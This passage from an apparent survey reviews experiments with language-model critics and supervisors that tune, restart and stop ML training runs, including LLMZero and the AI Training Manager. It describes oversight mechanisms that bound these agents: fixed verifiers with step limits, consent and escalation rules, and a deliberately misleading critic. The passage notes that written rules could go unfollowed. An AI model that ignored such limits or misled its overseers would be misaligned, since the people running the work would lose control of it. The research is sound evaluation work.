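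Another option is a validation gate, which compares the latest pick's score with the incumbent's. If the score is within a set tolerance of the incumbent's, the critic's new comment may influence the next pick. Otherwise the program discards the comment and picks at random. The gate needs no extra training runs, but it accepts or rejects each comment based on the previous pick's result, so it can intervene only after a round has been wasted. Over eight datasets, searches with this gate averaged 0.0003 AUC below random search, a difference well within the uncertainty.

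The researchers also tested a simpler gate, which switches to a random pick whenever the last pick failed to improve on the incumbent, and a learned detector. The detector is a small classifier that uses the latest score, its difference from the incumbent and how far the search has progressed. It recognized wasteful steps by a real critic with an AUC of 0.98. In complete searches on six datasets, the unfiltered critic averaged 0.0054 below random search, the detector 0.0002 below it, and the simple gate 0.0005 above it. Despite its accuracy, the detector had no visible advantage over the simple gate. There was also little harm to prevent, since the unfiltered critic lost much less in these runs than the typical 0.03 in the main experiment.

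The results gave no reason to include the critic with any of these gates. A gate that rejected every comment would turn the search into random search and match the baseline on average. A gated critic would therefore have to clearly beat the baseline to justify the resources it uses.

Trying several candidates per round and keeping the best offered more protection. When the critic was programmed to mislead, trying one candidate per round lost an average of 0.018 AUC over 12 datasets, while trying several lost 0.0004. One bad recommendation matters less when the search also tries others, although each extra candidate requires a training run unless its score is already stored.

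A gate can also act before the critic gives any feedback. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) had an agent consult a critic only when it was unsure, meaning its probabilities were spread over many actions or its top two actions were nearly tied. This gate doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong. On simulated household tasks, success rose from 24.6% to 78.3%, though part of that gain may come from fine-tuning the agent on its own successes. Still, an agent with 7 billion parameters and a critic with 3 billion performed about as well as an agent with 14 billion and no critic, so small critics are not always harmful.

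### Testing a critic before using it

A critic that predicts failure accurately can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether an agent was about to fail a task. The critic separated failing from successful runs with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, the best version of this setup made no difference to one agent and lowered another's score by about 26 percentage points.

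They explain this by comparing how many failures the critic fixes with how many successes it breaks. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The critic changes the success rate by pr − (1 − p)d, which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). A critic can therefore lower the success rate of an agent that rarely fails, because there are few failures to fix and many successes to break.

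Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these numbers on about 50 tasks, with and without the critic, before deciding whether to use it. In their pilot on household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. The agent's failure rate was above the break-even rate of 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the critic should help a little. On the full set of 202 tasks, it raised the success rate by 2.8 points.

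For a training loop, the equivalent pilot would be a handful of complete searches with and without the critic. Du and colleagues tried a test that needed less compute, rejecting any critic whose picks too often scored below the best pipeline found so far. The test couldn't tell good critics from bad ones, because a good critic finds a nearly unbeatable pipeline in the first round or two, and almost everything it tries after that scores lower.

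### CAAFE and other tasks

The experiment with stored scores is artificial, so Du and colleagues also tested a published system, CAAFE (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023, *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*). CAAFE uses a language model to create new columns for a data table. The model reads a description of the dataset and writes code for a column, such as one that marks patients who have both a fever and a runny nose. CAAFE then trains a classifier with and without the column on ten random splits of the data, and keeps the column if accuracy and AUC improve on average, however slightly. Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that this rule involves no statistical test.

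With GPT-4, CAAFE improved results on 11 of 14 datasets and raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822. About three-quarters of that gain came from one dataset on tic-tac-toe, where the model could write code that counts three in a row. With the weaker GPT-3.5, CAAFE improved results on only six.

Du and colleagues ran CAAFE with Llama-3.1-8B on their eight datasets. It lost 0.030 on Adult, 0.054 on a bank-marketing dataset and 0.090 on the credit-risk dataset, and gained no more than 0.004 on any dataset. The credit-risk dataset was the only one the same model had not harmed in the main experiment, so the harm does not depend on the dataset alone. The cause may also differ from that in the main experiment, since CAAFE keeps a column only if it improves the validation results. A loss on test data therefore suggests that it accepted columns that looked useful in validation but were not.

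Language models also have biases that could produce directional errors in this kind of work. *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data* (2024) compares the columns that models propose with those selected by an automatic search. The models tended to use simple operations, such as adding two columns, and rarely used more complex ones, such as averaging within groups. The columns from two of the models lowered average performance. Llama-3.1-8B was less affected, so weaker models do not always do worse.

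In other kinds of search, the 8B critic did little or no harm. It made no difference in credit scoring and changed the AUC or equivalent score by 0.003 or less in two text-classification searches. It improved the score by 0.001 in choosing forecasting methods and by 0.007 in choosing settings for document retrieval. Du and colleagues suspect that the critic does harm when its expectations about which models work conflict with the data. They did not test this. One test would be to hide the pipelines' names from the critic.

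### Stronger models and fuller comparisons

More recent models can beat random search by a wide margin where random search does poorly. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose training settings for a neural network that predicts how waves and fluids evolve. With 20 trials each, the model beat random search in all 36 matched comparisons. In the hardest setting, its typical error was 0.020, compared with 0.077 for random search.

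The model had much of this advantage before it saw any results: its first proposal typically beat 92% of the randomly chosen settings. It did react to feedback, since its next proposal changed when Chan and Mora Jimenez shuffled the scores among its earlier trials, but that does not show that the reaction improved the search.

Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested the value of feedback more directly. Claude Opus 5 controlled the training recipe of a program that predicts how mutations affect proteins, and chose which mutations to measure next. Across 36 datasets, the program ranked mutations no better under Claude than under a control that made random edits of similar size. The difference in the transformed rank correlation was −0.008 (95% interval −0.034 to +0.018). Six rounds of feedback brought no detectable gain over a single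 recommendation in the first round.

Opus 5 did better with a narrower job. When a fixed rule chose the measurements at random and the model edited only the recipe, the ranking improved by 0.043 over no edits, with gains on 31 of 36 datasets. The system kept recipe edits only if they improved a validation score, but it had no way to test a choice of future measurements in advance. With full control, Opus 5 found more of the best mutations than random edits did, so its weaker ranking may partly reflect a different goal. Zeng and Luo did not compare one recommendation with repeated feedback in the narrower setup, so it is unclear whether feedback contributed to its success.

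None of these comparisons isolates what a critic's comments add. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) comes closer. It tests a system that writes programs to control simulated machines. In one call, a language model diagnoses what went wrong from an image of a program's behavior, and another call rewrites the program. The baseline without a critic uses the diagnosis calls to write more programs instead. With a limit of 100 calls, the version with a critic solved three tasks in a median of 13, 20 and 24 calls, against 28, 46 and 43 without one.

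Wang then kept the critic but sometimes gave it an image from a different program. On a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the search needed an average of 5.5 calls with the right image, 9.5 with a blank one, 10.3 without a critic and 14.7 with the wrong image. The right image clearly beat the alternatives, so the benefit came from what the critic saw and not just from the extra call. With only ten searches per condition, the gap between the wrong image and no critic could be chance. In a separate comparison on this task, Wang limited the search to 20 calls, and the critic had no measurable benefit because diagnosing failures used up calls that could have produced new programs.

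## A supervisor that adjusts a run in progress

Unlike a critic that waits for the final score, a supervisor that acts during training can fix a run that is going badly, which may save days of computation on a large model. But its decisions are harder to judge, because once it changes a setting, the team can't see how the run would have gone otherwise unless it also trains a copy with the original settings.

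Rao and Advani's AI Training Manager adjusts a run in progress without access to the model's weights, its architecture, the training code or the goal of the training.

### From a measurement to a new setting

At regular points in a run, the manager receives the current settings, the latest measurements, recent evaluations, and a record of its earlier decisions and what followed them. Its fixed instructions contain general advice on interpreting training, a description of the task, and a list of the settings it may change.

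A reasoning model, GPT-5.4, reads all this and decides whether to act. If it acts, it specifies the change, the effect it expects and the measurements that should show that effect.

A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, then translates the decision into a command in a fixed format. It doesn't receive the measurements or the history, and its instructions are to preserve the decision, so it doesn't check the diagnosis.

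A fixed program, the verifier, checks the command against two kinds of limit. An absolute limit sets the range a setting may take over the whole run, and a step limit sets how far one decision may move it. For example, the limits might allow learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01 but let each decision at most halve or double the current value. Lowering the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 would then take four decisions. If a command is invalid, the system allows one retry, and if that is also invalid, it leaves the run unchanged.

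Since the verifier does not check the diagnosis, it can accept a command based on a wrong one. Suppose the validation loss rises because of an error in loading the validation data, but the manager attributes the rise to memorization and slightly increases the weight decay. The command has the right format and is within both limits, so the verifier accepts it. The limits reduce the damage one wrong decision can do, but Rao and Advani do not present them as a safety guarantee.

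Training continues while the models generate their reply. In the language-model test, evaluations took place every 500 steps, and the program sent each request 100 steps before an evaluation. A valid reply took effect soon after it arrived, and the program discarded any reply that took more than 500 steps.

This delay limits the information the manager has for its next decision. Suppose its reply to the request at step 400 takes effect at step 550. The evaluation at step 500 is too early to measure the change, and the next evaluation, at step 1,000, comes after the next request at step 900. At step 900, the manager may have newer training losses, but it has no validation result that reflects its last change. Later measurements go into the record as they arrive.

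### Memorization in a small language model

The first test used the small language model that memorized its 2,000 training stories. The model also had a side task, telling whether a story contained dialogue. The manager could change the learning rate, the weight decay, the weight of the side task in the total loss, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization.

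| Run | Training stories | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | 2,000 | 1.971 |
| Managed | 2,000 | 0.900 |
| Unmanaged | 20,000 | 0.663 |

Averaged over three seeds, the manager closed about 82% of the gap between training on the small dataset and training on one ten times as large. It raised dropout from 0 to as much as 0.20 and weight decay from 0 to as much as 0.029. It also cut the weight of the side task, which the model had already mastered. Over the three runs it received 57 requests, intervened 9 times, chose to do nothing 46 times and gave 2 invalid replies.

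A team would gain less from using the manager than the final losses suggest. Ordinary early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss stops improving, could have kept a model from before the loss rose in the unmanaged runs. Rao and Advani concede this. A fairer comparison would use the lowest validation loss that the unmanaged runs reached.

### Opposite faults in a robot arm

The other tests involved training a simulated two-joint robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The arm's controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outcomes, such as reaching the target safely, and penalizes bad ones, such as collisions.

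Rao and Advani made two bad versions of a healthy training recipe, one aggressive and one conservative. The aggressive version multiplied the learning rate of the network that chooses movements by ten and the incentive to explore by eight, and cut the collision penalty to a fifth. The conservative version cut that learning rate and the incentive to explore to a tenth, and multiplied the collision penalty by five. They also changed several other settings.

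| Recipe | Safe success, unmanaged | Safe success, managed |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.121 | 0.764 |
| Conservative | 0.413 | 0.705 |
| Healthy | 0.695 | not tested |

Safe success is the share of attempts in which the arm reaches the target without a collision. Each figure averages three seeds, with 720 final attempts per seed that the manager did not use in its decisions. The managed aggressive runs scored higher than the healthy recipe, but with so few seeds the difference could be due to chance.

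The manager intervened in 86 of 144 requests, a far higher rate than in the language-model test. Its changes left the settings different from the healthy recipe. In the aggressive runs, it raised the collision penalty to twice the healthy value and left several extreme settings alone. In the conservative runs, it raised the learning rate but kept the collision penalty at five or more times the healthy value. It could also return the network to an earlier saved version while keeping the current settings, but did so only once.

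These results do not show how much the manager relied on the measurements. Its instructions were the same for both recipes, but it also saw the current settings. A model that knows typical recipes could recognize a learning rate of 0.003 as high for this method before training began. In Chan and Mora Jimenez's experiment, too, a language model had much of its advantage before it saw any results. One test would be to give the manager measurements from a different run, much as Wang gave a critic the wrong image.

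### Predictions on record

Before each change, the manager recorded a prediction of what would happen and by when. A fixed script later compared measurements from before and after the change to check whether the predicted mechanism had appeared and whether task performance had developed as expected. A prediction counted as fully observed if both had happened, partially observed if one had, and not observed if neither had.

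In the language-model test, the script classed 5 of the 9 predictions as fully observed, 3 as partially observed and 1 as not observed. In the robot-arm tests, the counts were 64, 21 and 1 out of 86.

In the robot-arm tests, one decision often changed several settings, and the script checked all their expected effects against the same stretch of training. The results are therefore not independent, so Rao and Advani do not call the 74% of fully observed predictions an accuracy rate.

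A correct prediction does not show that the manager's change caused the outcome. In the managed aggressive runs, the collision rate fell throughout training, so a prediction of fewer collisions had a good chance of coming true at almost any point, whichever setting the manager had just changed. The manager also chose what to predict, and vague or cautious predictions come true more often.

Recording a prediction before making a change prevents the supervisor from fitting its explanation to the result afterward. To test whether the change helped, a team could save the run just before it, continue several copies with the change and several without, and compare them. Testing only a random sample of changes would limit the extra compute.

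### The manager without its history

In one more run with the aggressive recipe, Rao and Advani removed the manager's history. The manager still received the current measurements and settings, but not its earlier decisions and predictions or what happened after them.

In the run without its history, the manager intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 per run with the history. It repeatedly lowered the incentive to explore and raised the collision penalty before the effects of earlier changes could show. The run ended with a safe success rate of 0.656, compared with an average of 0.764 with the history.

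Each of these changes may have looked reasonable by itself. If the arm still collides too often, raising the collision penalty makes sense, unless the manager has just raised it and the controller has not had time to learn from the change.

Such a delay can lead to overcorrection. Suppose a quantity is 8 units too high. At each step, a supervisor corrects by half the error it sees, but each correction takes two steps to have an effect. At step 1 the supervisor sees an error of 8 and corrects by 4. At step 2 it still sees 8 and corrects by another 4. At step 3 the first correction has taken effect, so it sees 4 and corrects by 2. The corrections add up to 10, which overshoots by 2.

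A supervisor that keeps a record of its corrections can subtract those that have not yet taken effect from the error it measures. At step 2 the measured error is 8 and a correction of 4 is pending, so the supervisor corrects by 2, half of the remaining 4.

| Step | Error observed in both cases | Correction without history | Correction with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
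| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 |

With history, the total approaches 8 without passing it. Without history, the quantity falls to 2 too low, then rises to 0.5 too high, and gradually settles. If each correction equaled the whole observed error, the quantity would keep swinging between 8 too high and 8 too low. Corrections of a quarter of the error or less would never overshoot, but would take longer to remove the error.

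Small steps can partly make up for a missing history. But the manager's step limits did not prevent the repeated corrections, because they apply to each decision separately, so several permitted changes in a row can move a setting as far as one forbidden change. A fixed rule could block a second change to the same setting until a new evaluation has come in. Rao and Advani did not test whether such a rule would work as well as the history.

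The experiment gives stronger evidence that removing the history changed the manager's behavior than that it lowered the final score. If the manager still had a 14 in 24 chance of acting at each opportunity, it would act at all 24 in about two runs per million. Decisions within a run are not independent, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The lower score comes from a single run, and even if removing the history made no difference, a new run would land at least this far from the average of the other three about 13% of the time.

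Without its history, the manager still achieved about 83% of the improvement over the unmanaged aggressive recipe, so the current measurements and settings were enough for most of it. The experiment removed the past decisions, predictions and outcomes together, so it cannot show which of them the manager needs, and a bare list of recent changes might be sufficient.

### Recognizing a run that is going wrong

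Rao and Advani caused every fault on purpose and chose faults that were easy to interpret. They used three seeds per condition and did not compare the manager with a hand-written controller. They expect a hand-written controller to be simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable when a team knows the failure, its warning sign and its remedy in advance. They think a language model would be most useful in long runs with many goals and interacting faults, but they have not tested it in such runs.

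The tests also covered only faulty runs, so they give no estimate of how often the manager would harm a healthy one. A supervisor of ordinary training, however, would spend much of its time watching healthy runs.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize failing runs in advance, using 100 real training runs that failed and 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. When it was 10% away, language models did so 61% to 67% of the time.

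The researchers also had models monitor the runs in progress, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Language models caught 36% of the failures, and a conventional statistical model caught 41%. If 5% of runs failed, only about 9% of the language models' alarms would be correct. The manager had an easier task in the memorization test because the validation loss was already rising.

Models did better at predicting what a known change would do. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models, some with a code change that stopped part of the model from learning after step 150. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol saw a description of each run and its loss curve from before the change took effect. In all 36 pairs where only one run had the change, both predicted correctly which run would end with the lower loss. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098,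 close to the measured 0.116. On pairs that differed only in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time. A supervisor may therefore be better at predicting the effect of a change than at noticing that a run needs one.

### Large production runs

Companies have begun to use models to supervise the training of their own products. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for GPT-5.3-Codex. The agent also tracked patterns throughout training and proposed fixes.

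The Chinese developer MiniMax has its model M2.7 read the logs of reinforcement-learning runs, diagnose unusual measurements, debug code and adjust settings. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, states that M2.7 does 30% to 50% of the team's daily work on these experiments and that people review major decisions. In its announcement of the model, MiniMax says M2.7 also launches experiments and runs quick tests on its code fixes.

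Neither company reports how many interventions its model made, how many were wrong, or how similar runs went without it. A model can do half of the work and still make some runs worse. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a wider gap in testing. Researchers now test diagnoses on real incidents in AI computing clusters, but not the repairs that follow.

A repair depends most on identifying the cause of a problem, and a supervisor can be weak at this. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, reports that Claude was excellent at reading logs during incidents but still had trouble telling causes from correlations. He was discussing incident response in general, not training runs.

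It is easier to test whether a machine is broken than whether a learning rate is wrong. In the training system described in *SIGMA* (2025), language-model agents look for the machine that is disrupting a live job. The system treats their conclusion as a hypothesis, removes the suspected machine and checks whether the job recovers. A change to the learning rate may take thousands of steps to show its effect, and restoring the old value doesn't undo the training done in the meantime.

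Marin, an open project that trains language models, gives its monitoring agents much narrower authority. Its instructions, *Babysit Job*, tell an agent to check a job two minutes after it starts and then about every ten minutes. The agent may stop and resubmit the job and fix small bugs, such as a missing import. It must report complex failures to a person, and it may not restart or alter the cluster without consent. If the same error returns after one attempted fix, the agent must report it instead of trying again.

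The agent also counts restarts in a file, so that even after losing its earlier context it can recognize a job that keeps failing. These rules give the agent a simple history of its own actions, but they are written instructions that a model could fail to follow. Rao and Advani's verifier, by contrast, blocks a forbidden change whatever the model decides.

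## A supervisor that restarts and stops reinforcement-learning runs

Rao and Advani's manager rarely went back to a saved version of the network, but LLMZero, which Fang and colleagues built at Amazon, relies on doing so. One of its agents restarts training from saved versions with new settings, and the other stops runs that seem unable to beat the best score so far.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

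LLMZero works on post-training, a language model's further training after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The method in these experiments, called GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average score of the model's answers to the same question. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.

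A model trained only to earn points can drift far from its starting point and lose useful abilities. A KL penalty limits this drift. The KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word differ from those of a reference model, and is zero when they are identical. The training code multiplies the divergence by a coefficient and adds the result to the loss. A larger coefficient keeps the model closer to the reference, but one that is too large prevents it from learning much.

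The temperature setting controls how random the model's answers are, and the clip ratio limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer.

Checkpoint branching means loading a saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, and continuing training with different settings, so that several runs share the same early training. LLMZero loads only the weights, and resets the optimizer's memory of earlier steps and the position in the training data.

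### The tree search

The runs form a tree. The first run uses a default recipe, and each later run usually starts from a checkpoint of an earlier run, called its parent. A path through the tree is therefore a training schedule with several stages.

A fixed formula decides where to branch next. For each existing child c of a run p, the program computes

value(c) + 1.414 × √(ln N(p) / N(c)),

where N counts how often the search has visited each one. The value rises with the validation scores in that branch and falls with the share of its runs that crashed or stopped early. The second term favors branches that the search has rarely visited. The program also scores a child that doesn't exist yet, using the parent's own value and an equal share of the parent's visits.

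Suppose a parent has four visits and its only child has three. The second term is 0.96 for this child. A new child would be counted as having two visits, half the parent's total, so its term is 1.18. The program creates the new child unless the existing child's value exceeds the parent's by more than about 0.22.

The proposing agent then diagnoses the parent run, chooses the new settings and the checkpoint, and calculates how long to train. To avoid getting stuck with a bad first run, the program forces at least one fresh start for every five branched runs.

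At regular intervals, the stopping agent compares the current run's curves with those of the best completed run. Its instructions are to let the run continue when in doubt. It may stop a run only after step 10, and only if the validation score has no realistic chance of beating the best so far.

### Four tasks and two kinds of cost

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on questions about chemistry, biomedical papers, music theory and general science. They compared LLMZero, which had up to 16 runs per task, with four alternatives. The first two, random search and grid search, had eight full runs each. The third was a default recipe that engineers had tuned on other tasks. The fourth was a free-form agent, Claude Opus 4.6, which planned its own work and could also stop and restart runs. LLMZero used the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5.

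| Test score (%) | Untrained further | Default recipe | Random search | Free-form agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

LLMZero also beat grid search on every task, with relative gains of 6% to 15%. On the biomedical questions, for example, it scored 42.6% and grid search scored 39.0%, a relative gain of 9%.

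Some of these margins are small for test sets of 500 questions, where a score near 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. The general-science comparison with grid search also depends on an unlucky pick, because the grid run with the best validation score had the worst test score of the eight, 53.0%. The other seven scored between 55.1% and 58.0%, close to LLMZero's 58.5%.

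Calls to language models over the four tasks cost $48 for LLMZero and $3,545 for the free-form agent. LLMZero sends a fixed prompt at each stage, while the free-form agent keeps its whole conversation in the prompt. But LLMZero's runs used 28,188 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 2,505 for the free-form agent's. LLMZero was therefore cheaper overall only if a GPU-hour costs less than about 14 cents, well below normal rental prices.

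Fang and colleagues also compared LLMZero's first eight runs per task with the free-form agent's six to nine, and LLMZero was still ahead on all four tasks. The number of runs was similar, but LLMZero's runs used 13,939 GPU-hours in total, over five times as many as the free-form agent's.

### The music-theory run

The best schedule for music theory had four stages.

| Stage | Restart at step | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Clip ratio | Best validation (step) | Test |
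|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 70.0% (30) | 65.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 67.2% (33) | 65.8% |
| 3 | 40 | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 83.0% (153) | 82.2% |
| 4 | 140 | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 0.25 | 87.0% (180) | 82.2% |

After stage 1, the agent noted that the model was learning quickly and recommended caution. Besides the changes in the table, it halved the limit on each update's gradient size, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and started rescaling the answers' scores. The validation score then fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. The agent observed that the score had stopped rising, the updates had become smaller, and the KL loss was growing without any benefit. It concluded that its earlier changes had held the model back, so it reversed several of them, and the validation score rose to 83.0%.

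This may not have been a mistake, although it looks like one that was then successfully corrected. The 2.8-point drop is about one standard error for the difference between two scores on 500 questions, and the test score did not drop.

The rise to 83.0% is far too large to be chance, but stage 3 also trained for much longer. It reached its best score 113 steps after its restart, whereas stage 2 peaked after 13 steps and the stopping agent then ended it. Nobody knows what the cautious settings would have achieved with another hundred steps.

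Other runs on the same task suggest that longer training explains much of the gain. Grid search, which trained with fixed settings for five passes through the data instead of one, scored a little under 78% on the test. The free-form agent's first run reached 82.0% at step 90, before any restart. Training several copies from step 40 with each set of settings, all for the same length of time, would isolate the effect of the new settings.

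### Several settings changed at once

Even if the new settings caused the improvement, the run does not show which of them mattered. Stage 2 changed six settings as well as the planned length of training. Testing each of the six separately would take six more runs from the same checkpoint, or about 5,100 GPU-hours if each run used the 846 that stage 3 did. The entire music-theory search used 4,159. Every restart also resets the optimizer, so restarting with unchanged settings could alter the result too.

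Fang and colleagues defend changing settings together because their effects depend on each other. A higher learning rate may free a model from a plateau, but it may also make training unstable unless the KL penalty rises too. Someone who tried each change alone could wrongly reject both. This is a good reason to let a search make joint changes. A team that only wants a better model doesn't need to know which change helped, but this matters when the team or the agent applies the lesson to the next run.

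They also report that the largest gain on each task came from changing at least three settings together. But all 13 restarts on the four best paths changed at least three, so those paths include no smaller changes for comparison.

An experiment with fixed schedules gives better evidence. The researchers replayed the music-theory schedule on the other three tasks without looking at the training curves. They also tried a simpler schedule whose only changes were to allow longer answers and more answers per question as training went on.

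| Test score (%) | Music-theory schedule | Longer and more answers only | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical | 36.2 | 37.8 | 42.6 |
| General science | 58.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 |

In general science, allowing longer answers and more of them was enough. In chemistry, the other settings seem to have helped, but a schedule borrowed from music theory worked as well as one based on chemistry's own curves. The search clearly beat both fixed schedules only on the biomedical questions, and part of that advantage may come from choosing the best of 16 runs.

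The researchers' proposed rule of thumb, based on the four best paths, is to let the length and number of answers grow while settings such as the learning rate rise and fall. These rises and falls may be a response to the model's changing needs, or they could be the kind of overcorrection that Rao and Advani's manager showed when it lacked its history.

### Correct diagnoses and wrong remedies

People checked every observation in the diagnoses along the best paths against the measurements and found them all correct. This is good evidence that the agent can read training curves, but little evidence that it chose the right remedies. In two subjects, it saw the KL loss rise sharply with no gain in validation, and it chose opposite remedies. In chemistry, it raised the KL coefficient fivefold after a 16-fold rise in the loss. In music theory, it halved the coefficient after a 12-fold rise. The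 circumstances differed, since it had just doubled the coefficient in music theory, and validation improved both times.

Fang and colleagues report that 11 of 13 restarts improved validation, but their detailed results show ten increases, one tie and two decreases. All 13 are on the best paths, which the search selected because they ended with the highest validation scores, so the count leaves out restarts on less successful paths. Over the four complete searches, 12 of the 54 runs that followed the four initial ones set a new best validation score. This gives a better idea of how often a run advances the search, although setting a new best is a stricter standard than improving on the parent, and some of the 54 were fresh starts or repairs of crashed runs.

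A higher validation score does not always mean a better model. In general science, one restart that counts as an improvement raised the validation score from 62.0% to 62.2%, while the test score fell from 59.3% to 56.3%. The model's answers had become too uniform. The agent detected this and loosened the settings, which raised the test score to 58.5%, still below the earlier peak.

*Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnosis and remedy separately. The researchers planted 16 types of fault in reinforcement-learning runs, such as rewards that were too high or a model that repeated itself. A program identified the type of fault from the training measurements, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.5% for obvious faults and 42.2% for subtle ones. A language model then used the diagnosis to change the settings, and the researchers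 trained the model again.

The new settings reduced the severity of the fault in only 46% of cases, and the median case became slightly worse. If the changes had no effect and severity varied randomly between runs, about half the cases would improve. These remedies reduced severity in 73% of cases with faulty tools or environments but only 27% of those with faulty weight updates. Yet the diagnosis of obvious faults in weight updates was nearly perfect, with an F1 score of 95.5%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often a remedy worked when the diagnosis was right, so some of the failures may come from wrong diagnoses.

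*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that similar changes in reward can have different causes, which complicates diagnosis. It recommends judging supervisors by how their interventions affect later learning as well as by how accurate their diagnoses are.

### Fewer measurements, weaker models and a bad start

Fang and colleagues tested whether LLMZero's agents benefit from the measurements by removing all of them except the reward. They used a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters, a smaller set of music-theory questions and Claude Opus 4.8 as the supervisor. The test score fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. The size of the effect is uncertain because each version ran only once and, with 200 test questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. Both agents lost the measurements, so the result does not show which agent needs them.

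The score also depended on the choice of supervisor. In the same setup, it was 55.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as supervisor and 39.5% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A default run without search scored 44.0%. The gap between Haiku and the default run could be chance, but 16 runs under Haiku's supervision brought no visible benefit.

The researchers also started one search with a KL coefficient ten times the usual value. The best model came from a forced fresh start and scored 56.1%, while the best model descended from the bad first run scored 51.5%, a difference of only about nine questions. On the four main tasks, where the default was reasonable, the best schedules all descended from the first run.

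The proposing agent can also misread a measurement that nobody has explained to it. Language models often confused the share of updates that reached the clip limit with the share of answers cut off for length, so the researchers added descriptions of 12 measurements to the prompt.

Every method scored 0% on nine of the chemistry subtasks, and no schedule could help with these. GRPO learns from differences between the scores of answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when every answer scores zero.

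### Runs stopped by mistake

The stopping agent ended 36 of the 58 runs, or 62.1%, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the GPU time. A stopped run's checkpoints remain available, and its best score still counts. The winning music-theory run was one of those stopped. But stopping a run is a mistake if it would have gone on to beat the best score, and the search formula makes that mistake worse by lowering the branch's value.

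Fang and colleagues repeated the music-theory search without early stopping. The search was less than a third as efficient, and the test score was 82.8%, three questions better than the full system's 82.2%. They say that this gap, like the one from removing the plots (82.4%), is within the variation of a single seed. But removing multi-stage training lowered the score to 72.8%.

On this task, early stopping saved a lot of computing with no visible harm to the results. The experiment does not show how many stops were mistakes, because it ran a new search with different proposals instead of continuing the stopped runs. A search can also wrongly stop a good run and still find another that is equally good. A team could estimate the number of mistakes by taking a random sample of the runs the agent would stop and letting them finish.

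Zhao and colleagues propose that future tests of such agents report how many promising runs they stop by mistake. Their forecasting results suggest that this could be a problem in reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70 on pre-training loss curves but only 0.43 on reinforcement-learning runs, on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast. When the models chose which reinforcement-learning runs to continue after the first 20% of training, their forecasts worked no better than keeping the runs that were ahead at that point. A fixed rule might therefore be as good as LLMZero's agent at deciding which runs to stop, but Fang and colleagues did not compare the two.

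Researchers have measured mistaken stops for agents on other tasks. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping whenever a model judged its task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that limits such mistakes with a fixed stopping threshold, set in advance using attempts known to have succeeded. A team could set a threshold for training runs in the same way, but only after letting enough of them finish.

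## Agents that edit training code, compared with classical tuning

LLMZero's agents choose values for settings already built into the training code. An agent that edits the code can also change the model's architecture, the optimizer or anything else in the file. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program for agents of this kind. Many people have since run it, and its task is so simple that researchers could also give that task to older tuning algorithms that don't use a language model.

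### One file, five minutes, one number

Autoresearch trains a language model with about 50 million parameters. The agent may edit one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It may not edit a second file, which prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file.

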